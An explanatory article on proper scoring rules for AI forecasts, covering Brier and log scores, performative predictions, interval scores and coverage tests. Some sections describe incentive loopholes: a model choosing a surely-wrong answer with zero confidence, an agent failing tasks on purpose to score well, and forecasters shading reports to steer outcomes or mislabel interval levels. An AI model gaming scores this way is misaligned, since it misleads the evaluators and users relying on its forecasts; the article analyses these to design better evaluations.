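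The log score gives a threshold *c* a weight of 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), so a threshold of 99% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. The spherical score instead gives a threshold of 50% the most weight, about 2.8 times as much as thresholds near 0% or 100%.

Buja, Stuetzle and Shen introduced a more flexible family in 2005, which Gneiting and Raftery describe as containing both the Brier and the log score. Its weights have the shape of a beta distribution:

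*w*(*c*) = *c*^(α−1) · (1 − *c*)^(β−1).

Setting α = β = 1 gives half the Brier score, and α = β = 0 gives the log score. Unequal values put more weight on one side of 50%. With α = 5 and β = 2, the weight peaks at 80%, where it is 64 times as large as at 20%. That would suit the user whose threshold is 80%, but would be a poor choice for someone who also needs to know which tasks are almost certain to fail.

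### Choosing a score

The strongest reason to use the log score is that it gives more weight than the Brier score to errors in small probabilities. Suppose an event has a 0.1% chance and a forecaster says 1%. This error raises the expected Brier loss by 0.00008, less than a hundredth of the 0.01 increase from saying 60% for an even chance. Under the log score, the first error raises the expected loss by about a third as much as the second. A tenfold error in the probability of a rare but serious failure may well deserve that much weight.

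The disadvantage of log loss is that its penalty is unbounded. If a model assigns 100% to even one event that doesn't happen, its average log loss is infinite, however good its other forecasts were. This can easily happen with language models, because they often output round numbers. An evaluator can limit probabilities to the range from 1% to 99% before scoring, but then the score no longer distinguishes 0.1% from 1%. The limits also determine the largest possible penalty, so the evaluator should fix them before seeing any outcomes.

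With more than two options, the log score depends only on the probability of the option that occurred. Suppose the agent gives a 60% chance that all tests pass, 30% that some pass and 10% that none pass. If all pass, the log loss is 0.51 no matter how the agent divided the other 40%. The Brier score adds the squared errors over all the options, so it also depends on that division. It is 0.26 here but would be 0.24 if the agent had split the 40% evenly. Gneiting and Raftery report Bernardo's argument that only the probability near the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions, but they consider the argument debatable.

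The Brier score is a reasonable default for most yes-or-no forecasts because it is bounded and weights all thresholds equally. Paleka and colleagues recommend also reporting calibration and the log score.

### Splitting the Brier score

An average Brier score can be split into parts that show why a forecaster did badly. Group the predictions by stated probability. If a group has stated probability *f* and a share *o* of its events happened, its average loss is (*f* − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*), by the same algebra as in the proof of propriety. Averaging over groups, weighted by size, gives

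Brier score = calibration error + outcome variance − resolution.

Calibration error is the average of (*f* − *o*)². Outcome variance is *ō*(1 − *ō*), where *ō* is the share of all events that happened. Resolution is the average of (*o* − *ō*)², which measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones.

The agent gave all 60 tasks the same 90% probability, so they form one group. Its calibration error is (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, the outcome variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the resolution is 0, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Changing the forecast from 90% to 70% would remove the calibration error and lower the score to 0.21. To score below 0.21, the agent would have to distinguish the tasks it is more likely to complete from those it is more likely to fail.

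In the earlier alternative, the agent gave 40 tasks a 95% chance and the other 20 a 20% chance. Those forecasts have a calibration error of 0 and a resolution of 0.125, which gives a Brier score of 0.085.

The split is less reliable when groups are small. Even if every task really had a 70% chance and the agent said so, random variation over 60 independent tasks would produce an average calibration error of 0.0035. If every prediction has a different value, each group contains one outcome, and the calibration error equals the whole Brier score. Evaluators therefore usually combine similar probabilities into bins, which makes the equation approximate because the forecasts within a bin differ.

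### Comparing scores across question sets

Easy questions can lower a raw Brier score more than skill does. An agent that predicts a 95% chance of passing for every task in an easy set, where 95% of tasks pass, has an expected score of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The agent that separated its tasks into likely passes and likely failures scored higher, at 0.085.

The same effect distorts the average score on a set of questions with different base rates. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 about rare events with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but says 50% on the other questions has an average loss of 0.125. A second forecaster, who says 5% for every rare event but lowers the loss on the other questions from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.10. Ranking by the overall average would favour the second forecaster, who cannot foresee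 the rare events, even though those events may matter most. Reporting scores separately for the two kinds of question would show the difference.

Meteorologists adjust for difficulty with a skill score, which compares a forecaster's average loss with that of a reference forecast, usually the base rate. For the Brier score it is

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average loss) / (reference forecast's average loss).

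A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1 and the reference has a skill of 0. Against a constant forecast of 70%, the original agent has a skill of 1 − 0.25/0.21 = −0.19, and the agent that separated its tasks has a skill of 0.60. The agent with the easy tasks has a skill of 0 against its own base rate because its forecasts lack discrimination.

Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose a skill score is computed from a single forecast, and both the reference and the forecaster believe a task has a 70% chance of passing. The formula divides the forecaster's loss by the reference's loss, which is 0.09 if the task passes and 0.49 if it fails. Errors on passes therefore count more than five times as much, and the forecaster maximizes expected skill by reporting about 93% instead of 70%. Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain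 from such hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, so the problem matters mainly in small samples.

Subtracting the reference's loss instead of dividing by it keeps the score proper, because the forecaster's report doesn't affect the reference. Better still, the evaluator can give both forecasters the same questions, so that the outcome variance is the same for both and any difference in their Brier scores comes from calibration and resolution.

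### When calibration ranks the wrong forecaster first

A base-rate forecast can be better calibrated than a more useful one. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave in which one of 100 cardinals will become pope, with a separate question about whether each cardinal will be chosen. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since one of the 100 events happens. Another forecaster gives five front-runners 10% each and the other 95 cardinals about 0.5% each, and one of the front-runners becomes pope. This forecaster is worse calibrated, because 20% of the events in the 10% group happened and none in the 0.5% group did. But anyone who wanted to know the likely next pope would prefer these forecasts.

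Proper scores correctly rank the forecast with front-runners above the uniform one. The average Brier score falls from 0.0099 for the uniform forecast to 0.0085 for the one with front-runners, and the average log loss falls from 0.056 to 0.032. When the Brier score is split into calibration error and resolution, naming front-runners increases calibration error by 0.0005 but improves resolution by 0.0019.

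The example comes out this way partly because it covers only one conclave. With five front-runners and one pope, the observed frequency in their group can be only 0% or 20%, so the forecast of 10% had to look miscalibrated. Over many conclaves, it might prove accurate. But the uniform forecaster would remain perfectly calibrated too, so the more useful forecasts would still not score better on calibration.

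### Wrongly recorded outcomes

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its belief about the outcome the evaluator records. If the records contain errors, this belief can differ from its belief about what really happened. Suppose the evaluator records the wrong result for 5% of passes and 5% of failures. A task with a true 90% chance of passing then has a 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% chance of being recorded as a pass, so 86% is the best report under any strictly proper score. In general, an error rate η moves the best report from *q* to η + (1 − 2η)*q*, which is closer to 50%.

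Errors like these are common enough to affect scores. Paleka and colleagues cite a 1–5% error rate in earlier work that used a search-based system to resolve questions, and disputed decisions on the prediction market Polymarket. They calculated the effect on the log score when true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At an error rate of 5%, their formulas give an average loss of 0.550 for a forecaster who reports the true probabilities, and 0.545 for one who does the same but never goes below 9% or above 91%. The average improvement is small, but a single wrongly recorded outcome can give a near-certain forecast a very large loss.

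Errors in only one direction have a different effect. If weak tests let 10% of faulty work through but never reject good work, the best report for a task with a 70% chance of being correct is 73%. The evaluator can avoid the ambiguity by asking about the recorded event, such as whether the work will pass the hidden tests. If the question has to be about the real outcome, the evaluator can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of records by hand.

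### Letting the model choose what it predicts

A proper score gives a forecaster no reason to misreport its probability for a fixed event, but it can create a bad incentive when the forecaster also chooses the event. Suppose a model selects an answer and states its confidence *c* that the answer is correct, and the evaluator computes the Brier score of *c*. The model can then get a perfect score by choosing an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

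The problem also arises when the model is uncertain. If a model reports its true confidence *c* in its selected answer, its expected loss is *c*(1 − *c*). The expected loss is 0.24 if it selects its best answer and that answer has a 60% chance of being right, but only 0.0475 if it selects an answer with a 5% chance.

*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun et al., 2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, uses this formula for multiple-choice questions because its interface records only one selected answer and its confidence. Models are supposed to select the answer in which they have the most confidence, but the formula does not enforce this. The paper also reports accuracy, which would be very low for a model that exploited this loophole. The tested models averaged 59% accuracy even without access to news articles, so there is no sign that they exploited it.

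The best fix is to ask for a probability for every option and apply the Brier score to the full list. If the model must select one answer, the evaluator can add 1 to the Brier score when that answer is wrong. If the model reports the probability *c* that it assigns to its answer, the expected total loss by its own probabilities is (1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *c*) = 1 − *c*², which is lowest for the answer with the highest probability.

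An agent that predicts whether it will succeed at a task can similarly forecast 0%, fail on purpose and get a perfect Brier score. Adding a loss of 1 for failure removes this incentive too, since deliberate failure then results in a total loss of 1 and an honest attempt results in a lower loss on average. The problem becomes pressing when developers use such scores as training rewards.

### Predictions that change their outcomes

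A forecast can also influence the outcome through the people who read it. Researchers call predictions that affect their own outcomes "performative". Most work on scoring rules assumes that forecasts do not affect outcomes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

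Suppose an operator gives more computing time to tasks that the agent expects to pass, so that if the agent reports a probability *p* of passing, the actual chance is 0.2 + 0.4*p*. A report is self-consistent, or a "fixed point", if it equals the chance that results from it. The only such report here is 1/3, which has an expected Brier loss of 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.222. But the expected loss for any report is 0.2 + 0.2*p*², which is lowest at *p* = 0. The agent can therefore lower its expected loss to 0.200 by reporting 0, although the task still has a 20% chance of passing. The false report reduces the loss because it makes failure more likely, and so makes the outcome easier to predict.

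A prediction that influences its outcome is a fixed point if it equals the event's probability once the prediction has been made. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that the report with the best expected score is usually not a fixed point. For every strictly proper score, the paper constructs situations in which the only fixed point is not the best report. It also proves that if the influence of predictions on outcomes varies smoothly and at random, the best report is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside reports of exactly 0 or 1. This happens because a small departure from honesty worsens the expected score by an amount proportional to its square, while making the outcome more predictable improves it in proportion to the departure itself, so the gain exceeds the loss when the departure is small.

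The resulting errors can be large. For a yes-or-no event scored with the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound implies that the best report differs from the actual chance by at most half the slope of the influence. In the agent's case, the slope is 0.4 and the difference is 0.2, the largest the bound allows.

Fixed points can also be harmful. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under their formula for the prediction's influence, 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points, because reporting any of them makes the chance of a run equal to the reported figure. The honest reports of 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier loss, 0.09, though reporting 90% makes a run very likely. The lowest expected loss, 0.054, comes from predicting a run with certainty,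 which makes the chance of one 94.6%.

This does not mean that current models make such reports. To make them, a forecaster must take its own influence into account, and ordinary training on past events does not directly reward this. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways the behaviour could still arise. A model might search over possible reports for the one with the best expected score, or developers might repeatedly keep the models with the best scores. A model trained only on past events might also behave differently once its predictions can affect outcomes.

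#### Proposed repairs

One proposal is to choose a different proper score. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that suitable scores can bring the best report as close to the actual chance as desired, if the influence has a known limit. Their scores grow exponentially with *p*. One of these, with *H*(*p*) = −*e*^(20*p*)/20, moves the agent's best report from 0 to 36.7%, when the actual chance is 34.7%. But this score penalizes a small error near 90% about nine million times as much as the same error near 10%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that penalties must vary this extremely under any score that achieves such accuracy, and that with three or more outcomes no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

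A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an earlier forum post on the problem, suspected that a "skill-free" scoring rule could restore honesty. If "skill-free" means that an honest forecaster expects the same loss whatever the probabilities are, no strictly proper score qualifies, because strict propriety requires this expected loss, *H*, to be strictly concave in the probabilities, not constant.

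*Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, proposes treating the outcome probabilities as constants during training, so that the model learns to match the outcomes without receiving credit for changing them. In the agent's case, suppose the first report is 0. The observed pass rate is then 20%, so the next report is 20%. That raises the pass rate to 28%, and the following reports are 28%, 31.2% and so on, approaching the fixed point of 1/3. When several fixed points exist, the starting point determines which one the model reaches, so the model could still settle on a harmful one.

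A decision maker can also ask for conditional predictions, such as the chance of success under each available plan. Each forecast then accounts for the decision maker's response, but the forecaster can still influence which plan is chosen. Hudson recounts an example from Othman and Sandholm in which two plans have a 50% and a 25% chance of success. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker takes the better plan, and the expected log loss is 0.69. If the forecaster says 20% for the better plan and 25% for the worse one, the decision maker takes the worse plan, and the expected loss falls to 0.56. Boeken and colleagues likewise find that conditioning can make the correct forecast well defined, but classical proper scores may still fail to elicit it.

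Hudson's solution is to have two or more predictors compete. Each is scored on how much better it does than the others, so none gains by making the outcome more predictable. The decision maker uses the most favourable prediction for each plan. In the example, if one predictor gives the better plan 20% and the other gives its honest estimate of 50%, the decision maker still takes that plan, and the dishonest predictor loses by an average of 0.22. The proof assumes that all predictors have the true probabilities, and Hudson tested the method only in a toy environment, so it is unclear how well it would work with real models that have different information.

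If an evaluator only wants to measure forecasting ability, it is simpler to keep the predictions sealed until the outcomes are known. Operators cannot use sealed predictions to allocate computing time, so if they need the predictions, the evaluator can withhold a random subset and score only that subset.

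## Scoring intervals and whole distributions

Because the bounds of an equal-tailed interval are quantiles, an evaluator can score the interval by scoring each bound and adding the results. The usual loss for one quantile is the quantile loss, also called the pinball loss. If the forecaster states *r* as the quantile at level τ and the outcome is *y*, the loss is

τ(*y* − *r*) if *y* ≥ *r*, and (1 − τ)(*r* − *y*) if *y* < *r*.

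Suppose the coding agent predicts a 95% chance of finishing a task within 40 minutes. Each minute above 40 adds 0.95 to the loss, and each minute below 40 adds 0.05. The loss is 9.5 if the task takes 50 minutes and 0.5 if it takes 30. For a median, τ is 0.5, so the loss is half the absolute error.

The expected loss is lowest when the forecaster reports the quantile it believes in. Let *F*(*r*) be its probability that the outcome is at most *r*. Raising *r* slightly increases the loss at a rate of 1 − τ if the outcome is below *r*, and reduces it at a rate of τ if the outcome is above. The slope of the expected loss is

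(1 − τ)*F*(*r*) − τ(1 − *F*(*r*)) = *F*(*r*) − τ.

The slope is negative when *F*(*r*) is below τ and positive when it is above, so the minimum is at the *r* where *F*(*r*) = τ, which is by definition the τ quantile.

### The interval score

Write α for the share of outcomes that an interval should miss, so that α is 0.1 for a 90% interval. The lower bound *l* is then the quantile at level α/2, and the upper bound *u* is the quantile at level 1 − α/2. Adding the two quantile losses and multiplying by 2/α gives the interval score:

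(*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval).

If the outcome is inside the interval, the score is the interval's width. Gneiting and Raftery trace the formula, also called the Winkler score, to Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972.

For example, suppose the agent's 90% interval is 10 to 40 minutes and the task takes 50. The interval is 30 minutes wide, the outcome is 10 minutes above it, and 2/α is 20, so the score is 30 + 20 × 10 = 230. The quantile losses are 2 for the lower bound and 9.5 for the upper, and multiplying their sum by 2/α gives the same score, 20 × 11.5 = 230.

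To find the best upper bound directly, consider raising *u* by one small unit. This adds one unit of width whatever happens, and it saves 2/α units of penalty if the outcome lies above *u*. The slope of the expected score is

1 − (2/α) · P(*Y* > *u*),

where *Y* is the uncertain outcome. The slope is zero when P(*Y* > *u*) = α/2. The same argument for *l* gives P(*Y* < *l*) = α/2. For a 90% interval, each tail should hold 5%.

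The table shows the effect of stating a different interval. It assumes the forecaster believes that a task has a median time of 20 minutes, a 5% chance of taking less than 10 minutes and a 5% chance of taking more than 40, and that the logarithm of the time is normally distributed.

| Stated 90% interval | Actual chance of containing the time | Score if the task takes 25 minutes | Score if it takes 50 | Expected score |
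|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 30 | 58% | 15 | 415 | 58.2 |
| 10 to 40 | 90% | 30 | 230 | 39.9 |
| 5 to 60 | 99.5% | 55 | 55 | 55.8 |

The honest interval has the lowest expected score by a large margin, although either of the others can beat it on a single task.

### Why the penalty has to match the level

The factor 2/α determines which interval is best. If an evaluator replaces it with another number λ, the slope for the upper bound becomes 1 − λ · P(*Y* > *u*), and the best interval leaves probability 1/λ in each tail, so its level is 1 − 2/λ. That level is 90% with λ = 20 but 80% with λ = 10, in which case the forecaster in the table would do best by stating about 12 to 34 minutes. An agent trained with λ = 10 could therefore learn to give 80% intervals and label them 90%. If λ is 2 or less, the best interval is a single point at the median.

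If the score instead adds a fixed penalty for each miss, regardless of distance, the forecaster does best to include only the values whose probability density is above 1 divided by the penalty. When an outcome is very uncertain, its density may be below that threshold everywhere, and the best report is again a single point, even though this is when users most need a wide interval.

A simulation by Gneiting and Raftery includes intervals of this kind. They generated a series in which both the mean and the spread of the next value depend on the current value, then compared three methods of constructing 95% intervals over 100,000 steps.

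| Method | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles at each step | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| The same interval at every step | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Smallest average width with 95% coverage overall | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

All three methods have the right coverage, and the minimum-width method has the narrowest intervals on average. It saves width by shrinking the interval to a single point when the spread is largest and making up the lost coverage at easier steps. A fixed penalty of about 18 per miss would produce the same intervals. Comparing only coverage and average width would lead someone to choose this method, but the true quantiles correctly get the better interval score.

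### Scoring on a logarithmic scale

The interval score has the same unit as the quantity being forecast, so large quantities can dominate an average. If the agent states 100 to 400 minutes for a long task that takes 500, its score is 2,300, ten times the score in the earlier example, although the forecast was wrong by the same proportion. The problem is worse when questions use different units. *QuantSightBench* includes a question about the annual silver deficit in millions of ounces and another about deaths in an air crash. Asking for the deficit in ounces would multiply that question's contribution to a raw average by a million.

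For positive quantities, an evaluator can take logarithms of both bounds and the outcome before computing the score. For the interval of 10 to 40 minutes and an outcome of 50, this gives

ln(40/10) + 20 × ln(50/40) = 1.39 + 4.46 = 5.85.

The long task has the same score, because the score depends only on ratios. *QuantSightBench* averages these scores over its questions and calls the result the mean log interval score.

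Taking logarithms keeps the score proper for quantiles because the logarithm preserves order. A task takes less than 10 minutes exactly when the logarithm of its time is less than ln 10, so if 10 is the 5% quantile of the time, ln 10 is the 5% quantile of its logarithm. A forecaster whose believed interval is 10 to 40 minutes should therefore report it whether the score uses times or their logarithms. This doesn't hold for means, since the logarithm of a mean generally differs from the mean of the logarithms.

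The choice of scale changes how imperfect forecasters compare. If a task takes 40 minutes, an estimate of 20 is wrong by 20 minutes and an estimate of 80 is wrong by 40, but on the log scale both errors are 0.69. Scoring on the log scale therefore gives more weight to underestimates and to short tasks than scoring in minutes does.

In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) compared raw-scale and log-scale scores for forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths from seven models in 32 European locations. The models' ranking for a single forecast was usually similar on both scales, but rankings based on average scores changed considerably because the raw averages mostly reflected large countries and epidemic peaks. Models that missed a downturn after a peak were penalized heavily on the raw scale, while those that missed the start of a new wave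 were penalized more on the log scale.

The best scale depends on the purpose. A user who schedules work around an agent's estimates loses actual minutes when the estimates are wrong, so the raw score better reflects that loss. The score on the log scale is more suitable for measuring how well the agent predicts its own speed across tasks of very different lengths. Bosse and colleagues note that in epidemiology, the raw scale's extra weight on large outbreaks can be an advantage, because those outbreaks matter most for public health.

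#### Zeros and negative values

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a lower bound of 0 minutes makes the log interval infinitely wide. A common solution is to add a small constant *a* to the bounds and the outcome before taking logarithms. With *a* = 1 minute, an interval of 0 to 5 has a width of ln 6 = 1.79, and the score in the main example changes only from 5.85 to 5.68. Bosse and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that the constant makes little difference to values above 5*a*. A very small *a* gives tiny quantities too much weight; when they set *a* to 0.001, the locations with the fewest cases and deaths had the highest scores. A very large *a* gives nearly the same weights as no transformation.

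Quantities such as profits or temperature changes have no lower limit, so adding a constant cannot guarantee positive values. The evaluator can instead divide the bounds and the outcome by a typical size taken from earlier data, or apply an increasing function defined for all numbers, such as the inverse hyperbolic sine. Dropping questions with zero or negative outcomes is a poor alternative because it hides the failures of forecasters who never considered such outcomes.

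The evaluator has to choose any transformation without using the forecast or the outcome. Dividing each score by the time the task actually took, in order to measure relative error, makes the score improper because it gives short outcomes more weight. The forecaster whose honest interval is 10 to 40 minutes would then do best by stating about 8.4 to 33.5.

Bosse and colleagues show that taking the logarithm of a score after it has been computed is improper, and overconfident models scored best in their simulated example. Suppose one agent scores 30 on nine tasks and 230 on the tenth, while another, with intervals half as wide, scores 15 on six tasks and 115 on four. The agent with wider intervals has the lower, and so better, average score (50 against 55), but the other agent has the lower average logarithm (3.52 against 3.60) because the logarithm shrinks the large penalties.

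### Equal tails or the shortest interval

The shortest interval with a 90% chance of containing the outcome is the sharpest, but it does not always have the best expected interval score. It is the same as the equal-tailed interval when the distribution is symmetric with a single peak. Task times usually have a long upper tail, which makes the two differ. For the forecaster whose equal-tailed interval is 10 to 40 minutes, the shortest 90% interval is about 7.9 to 35.5 minutes, with a 1.4% chance of a time below it and an 8.6% chance of one above. It is about two minutes narrower, but its expected interval score is worse, at 42.2 instead of 39.9. If an evaluator asks for the shortest interval and then grades with the interval score, the forecaster can expect a better score by reporting the equal-tailed interval.

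Changing the score does not generally solve this. A property of a distribution is "elicitable" if there is some score for which only reporting that property gives the lowest expected loss. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) shows that the equal-tailed interval is elicitable but the shortest interval is not, if forecasters may hold a reasonably broad range of beliefs.

One of their examples, which comes from Frongillo and Kash, shows why. Consider two possible beliefs about a task:

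- Belief A gives a 90% chance that the task takes under 1 hour and a 10% chance that it takes 2 to 5 hours, with all times within each range equally likely.
- Belief B gives a 90% chance of under 2 hours and a 10% chance of 2 to 5 hours, again spread evenly.

The shortest 90% interval is 0 to 1 hour under A and 0 to 2 hours under B. A forecaster who is 99% sure of A and 1% sure of B puts 89.55% of its probability on the first hour and 0.45% on the second, so its shortest 90% interval is 0 to 2 hours. The interval is the same for any nonzero weight on B, however small.

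No suitable score exists, because it would have to give 0 to 1 hour the lower expected loss under A, but 0 to 2 hours the lower expected loss whenever B has any weight. The expected loss under a mixture is the weighted average of the expected losses under A and B, so a tiny weight on B can change the comparison only by a tiny amount.

Brehmer and Gneiting extend the result to many other distributions, but their proof needs beliefs with gaps, meaning ranges of values that have no probability. They leave open whether a score could elicit the shortest interval when every value has positive density, as in a mixture of normal distributions. At the 100% level, *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* (2019) shows that suitable scores exist if they are allowed to be infinite.

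No score elicits a response to a request for any interval with a 90% chance of containing the outcome, either. Scores can elicit equal-tailed intervals, which also stay the same when the evaluator changes scale. The shortest interval can change with the scale. The forecaster's shortest 90% interval is 7.9 to 35.5 minutes when length is measured in minutes, but 10 to 40 minutes when it is measured on the log scale.

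Equal-tailed intervals have many proper scores, since applying any increasing transformation to the bounds and the outcome in the interval score gives another. But Brehmer and Gneiting prove that, among sums of two quantile losses, the interval score is essentially the only one that treats misses above and below alike and does not change when every value shifts by the same amount. They also note that forecasting competitions on energy, retail sales and COVID-19 have used versions of the score.

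When the outcome is a count, several intervals can be equally good. Suppose the number of failed tests is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. At the 80% level, the intervals 1 to 2, 0 to 2, 1 to 3 and 0 to 3 all have an expected score of 3, although their coverage ranges from 80% to 100%. A perfect forecaster can therefore have coverage above the nominal level, which makes coverage tests harder to interpret for small counts.

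### Several quantiles or a whole distribution

If a model states a full distribution, the evaluator can use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. With *F*(*x*) as the stated probability that the outcome is at most *x*, it is

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1{*y* ≤ *x*})² d*x*,

where 1{*y* ≤ *x*} is 1 if the outcome is at most *x* and 0 otherwise. For each *x*, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the event that the task finishes within *x* minutes. The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all possible deadlines. It also equals twice the quantile loss averaged over all levels from 0 to 1, and for a forecast that consists of one number it is the absolute error. Waghmare and Ziegel note that it is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, and that it is the most popular score for numerical forecasts in meteorology.

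An equivalent formula is useful when a model produces samples instead of a curve:

CRPS = E|*X* − *y*| − ½ E|*X* − *X*′|,

where *X* and *X*′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from the draws to the outcome, and the second is a credit for the spread of the draws. Suppose three draws for a task are 15, 20 and 40 minutes and it takes 50. The average distance to the outcome is 25. Over all nine ordered pairs, including each draw with itself, the average distance between draws is 11.1, so the score is 25 − 5.6 = 19.4. This treats the three draws as the entire forecast. To estimate the score of the distribution behind them, the evaluator should average only over the six pairs of different draws, which gives 16.7.

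Models more often state a few quantiles. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe the weighted interval score for this case. For a median *m* and *K* central intervals that should miss shares α₁, …, α*ₖ* of outcomes, it is

WIS = [½|*y* − *m*| + Σ (α*ₖ*/2) · IS*ₖ*] / (*K* + ½),

where IS*ₖ* is the interval score of each interval and the sum runs over all *K* of them. Suppose the agent's 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles are 10, 15, 20, 27 and 40 minutes, and the task takes 50. The 90% interval scores 230. The 50% interval has a width of 12 and a penalty of 4 × 23, so it scores 104. The median is wrong by 30. The weighted interval score is

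(15 + 0.05 × 230 + 0.25 × 104) / 2.5 = 21.

With these weights, the result equals twice the average quantile loss over the five stated quantiles. As a forecaster adds more evenly spaced levels, the weighted interval score approaches the CRPS. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a US collection of COVID-19 forecasts, used a median and 11 intervals. Bracher and colleagues found that the score computed from these was very close to the CRPS in their examples.

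The weights also reduce the penalty for extreme misses. Each weight α*ₖ*/2 cancels the factor 2/α*ₖ* in the penalty, so when the outcome is outside every interval, one more minute of error adds 1 to the weighted score, compared with 20 to the score of the 90% interval alone. An evaluator who is mainly worried about missed deadlines should report the 90% interval's score as well.

#### Comparison with the log score

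For a continuous quantity, the log score uses the forecast's density at the outcome in place of a probability. Its one practical advantage over the CRPS is that changing the scale does not affect the difference between two forecasters' scores. But an evaluator cannot compute the log score from quantiles alone, and it gives no credit for probability close to the outcome.

Bracher and colleagues show that the log score and the weighted interval score can rank the same two forecasts differently. Their example has two forecasts of a count, with means of 60 and 80, and the one with the lower mean is more spread out. The outcome is 190. Lower is better for both scores. The forecast with mean 60 has the better log score, 9.37 against 9.69, because its heavier tail gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The forecast with mean 80 has the better weighted interval score, 87.8 against 103.9, because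 its quantiles were closer to 190. If the count were hospital beds needed, a planner who prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds with the mean-80 forecast and 118 with the mean-60 forecast, so the weighted interval score better reflects how useful the forecasts would have been. Bracher and colleagues nonetheless consider the log score more appropriate when a single badly wrong forecast would have severe consequences.

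### Reporting width and misses beside the score

Two agents can have the same interval score even if one's intervals are too wide and the other's are too narrow. Suppose one agent states 90% intervals 50 minutes wide and never misses in ten tasks. Another states 90% intervals 20 minutes wide and misses three times in ten, by 5 minutes each. The cautious agent scores 50 on every task. The overconfident agent averages 20 for width plus 20 × 15/10 = 30 for misses, which is also 50. The cautious agent should narrow its intervals and the overconfident one should widen them, but their developers couldn't work out which to do from the score alone.

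An evaluator should therefore report the score along with the average interval width and the share of misses. *QuantSightBench* plots coverage against its log interval score, and the plot revealed one model whose intervals were wide but still missed many outcomes. Counting misses above and below the interval separately also helps. If all three of the overconfident agent's misses were tasks that took longer than its upper bound, it should raise its upper bounds, since lowering its lower bounds would only widen the intervals. Bracher and colleagues recommend splitting the weighted interval score the same way, into width, penalties for forecasts that were too high, and penalties for forecasts that were too low.

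A few large misses can also make up most of an average score. In the table of three intervals, one outcome of 50 minutes adds 200 to the honest forecaster's total, nearly as much as the combined width of seven intervals. When two agents face the same tasks, an unusually slow task is likely to raise both scores. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, therefore recommends comparing models by the difference between their scores on each case, rather than looking at each model's raw scores separately.

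## Testing whether intervals cover as often as they claim

The coding agent's 90% intervals missed 12 of 60 task times, twice the 6 expected at that level. A coverage test measures how unusual 12 misses would be if the intervals really had 90% coverage. The basic test assumes that predictions are independent. If misses cluster within sessions, the same 12 misses are weaker evidence against 90% coverage.

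The evaluator starts from the hypothesis that the agent's claim is true and each interval has a 10% chance of missing. The number of misses *X* in 60 intervals then has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 60 tosses of a biased coin. The evaluator counts the actual misses and calculates how often a forecaster whose claim is true would miss at least that many times:

P(*X* ≥ 12) = Σ C(60, *k*) · 0.1^*k* · 0.9^(60−*k*) ≈ 0.015.

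The sum runs over *k* from 12 to 60, and C(60, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 60 tasks. A forecaster with true 90% intervals would do at least this badly in about one in 70 tests of this size.

Statisticians call this probability a p-value, and many researchers reject the hypothesis when it is below 5%. With 60 intervals, that means rejecting at 11 or more misses, which an accurate forecaster has 3.4% of the time. Ten misses would not be enough, because an accurate forecaster has 10 or more 7.3% of the time. The probability that the agent's claim is true also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand, so it is not the same as the p-value.

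The calculation is one-sided because it treats only an excess of misses as evidence against the agent. An evaluator who also wants to detect intervals that are too wide needs a two-sided test. A simple version doubles the smaller tail probability, which gives 0.029 here. The evaluator should choose between the one-sided and two-sided tests before seeing the results. The one-sided test is safer for small counts, where even a perfect forecaster's coverage can exceed the nominal level.

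### Kupiec's test

Financial regulators faced the same problem with banks' risk models. A bank's 1% value-at-risk is a loss that it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a test based on how often losses exceed the stated amount. For *x* misses among *n* predictions that should each miss with probability α, the test statistic is

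LR = 2 · [*x* · ln((*x*/*n*)/α) + (*n* − *x*) · ln((1 − *x*/*n*)/(1 − α))].

The agent's record gives

LR = 2 · [12 · ln(0.2/0.1) + 48 · ln(0.8/0.9)] ≈ 5.33.

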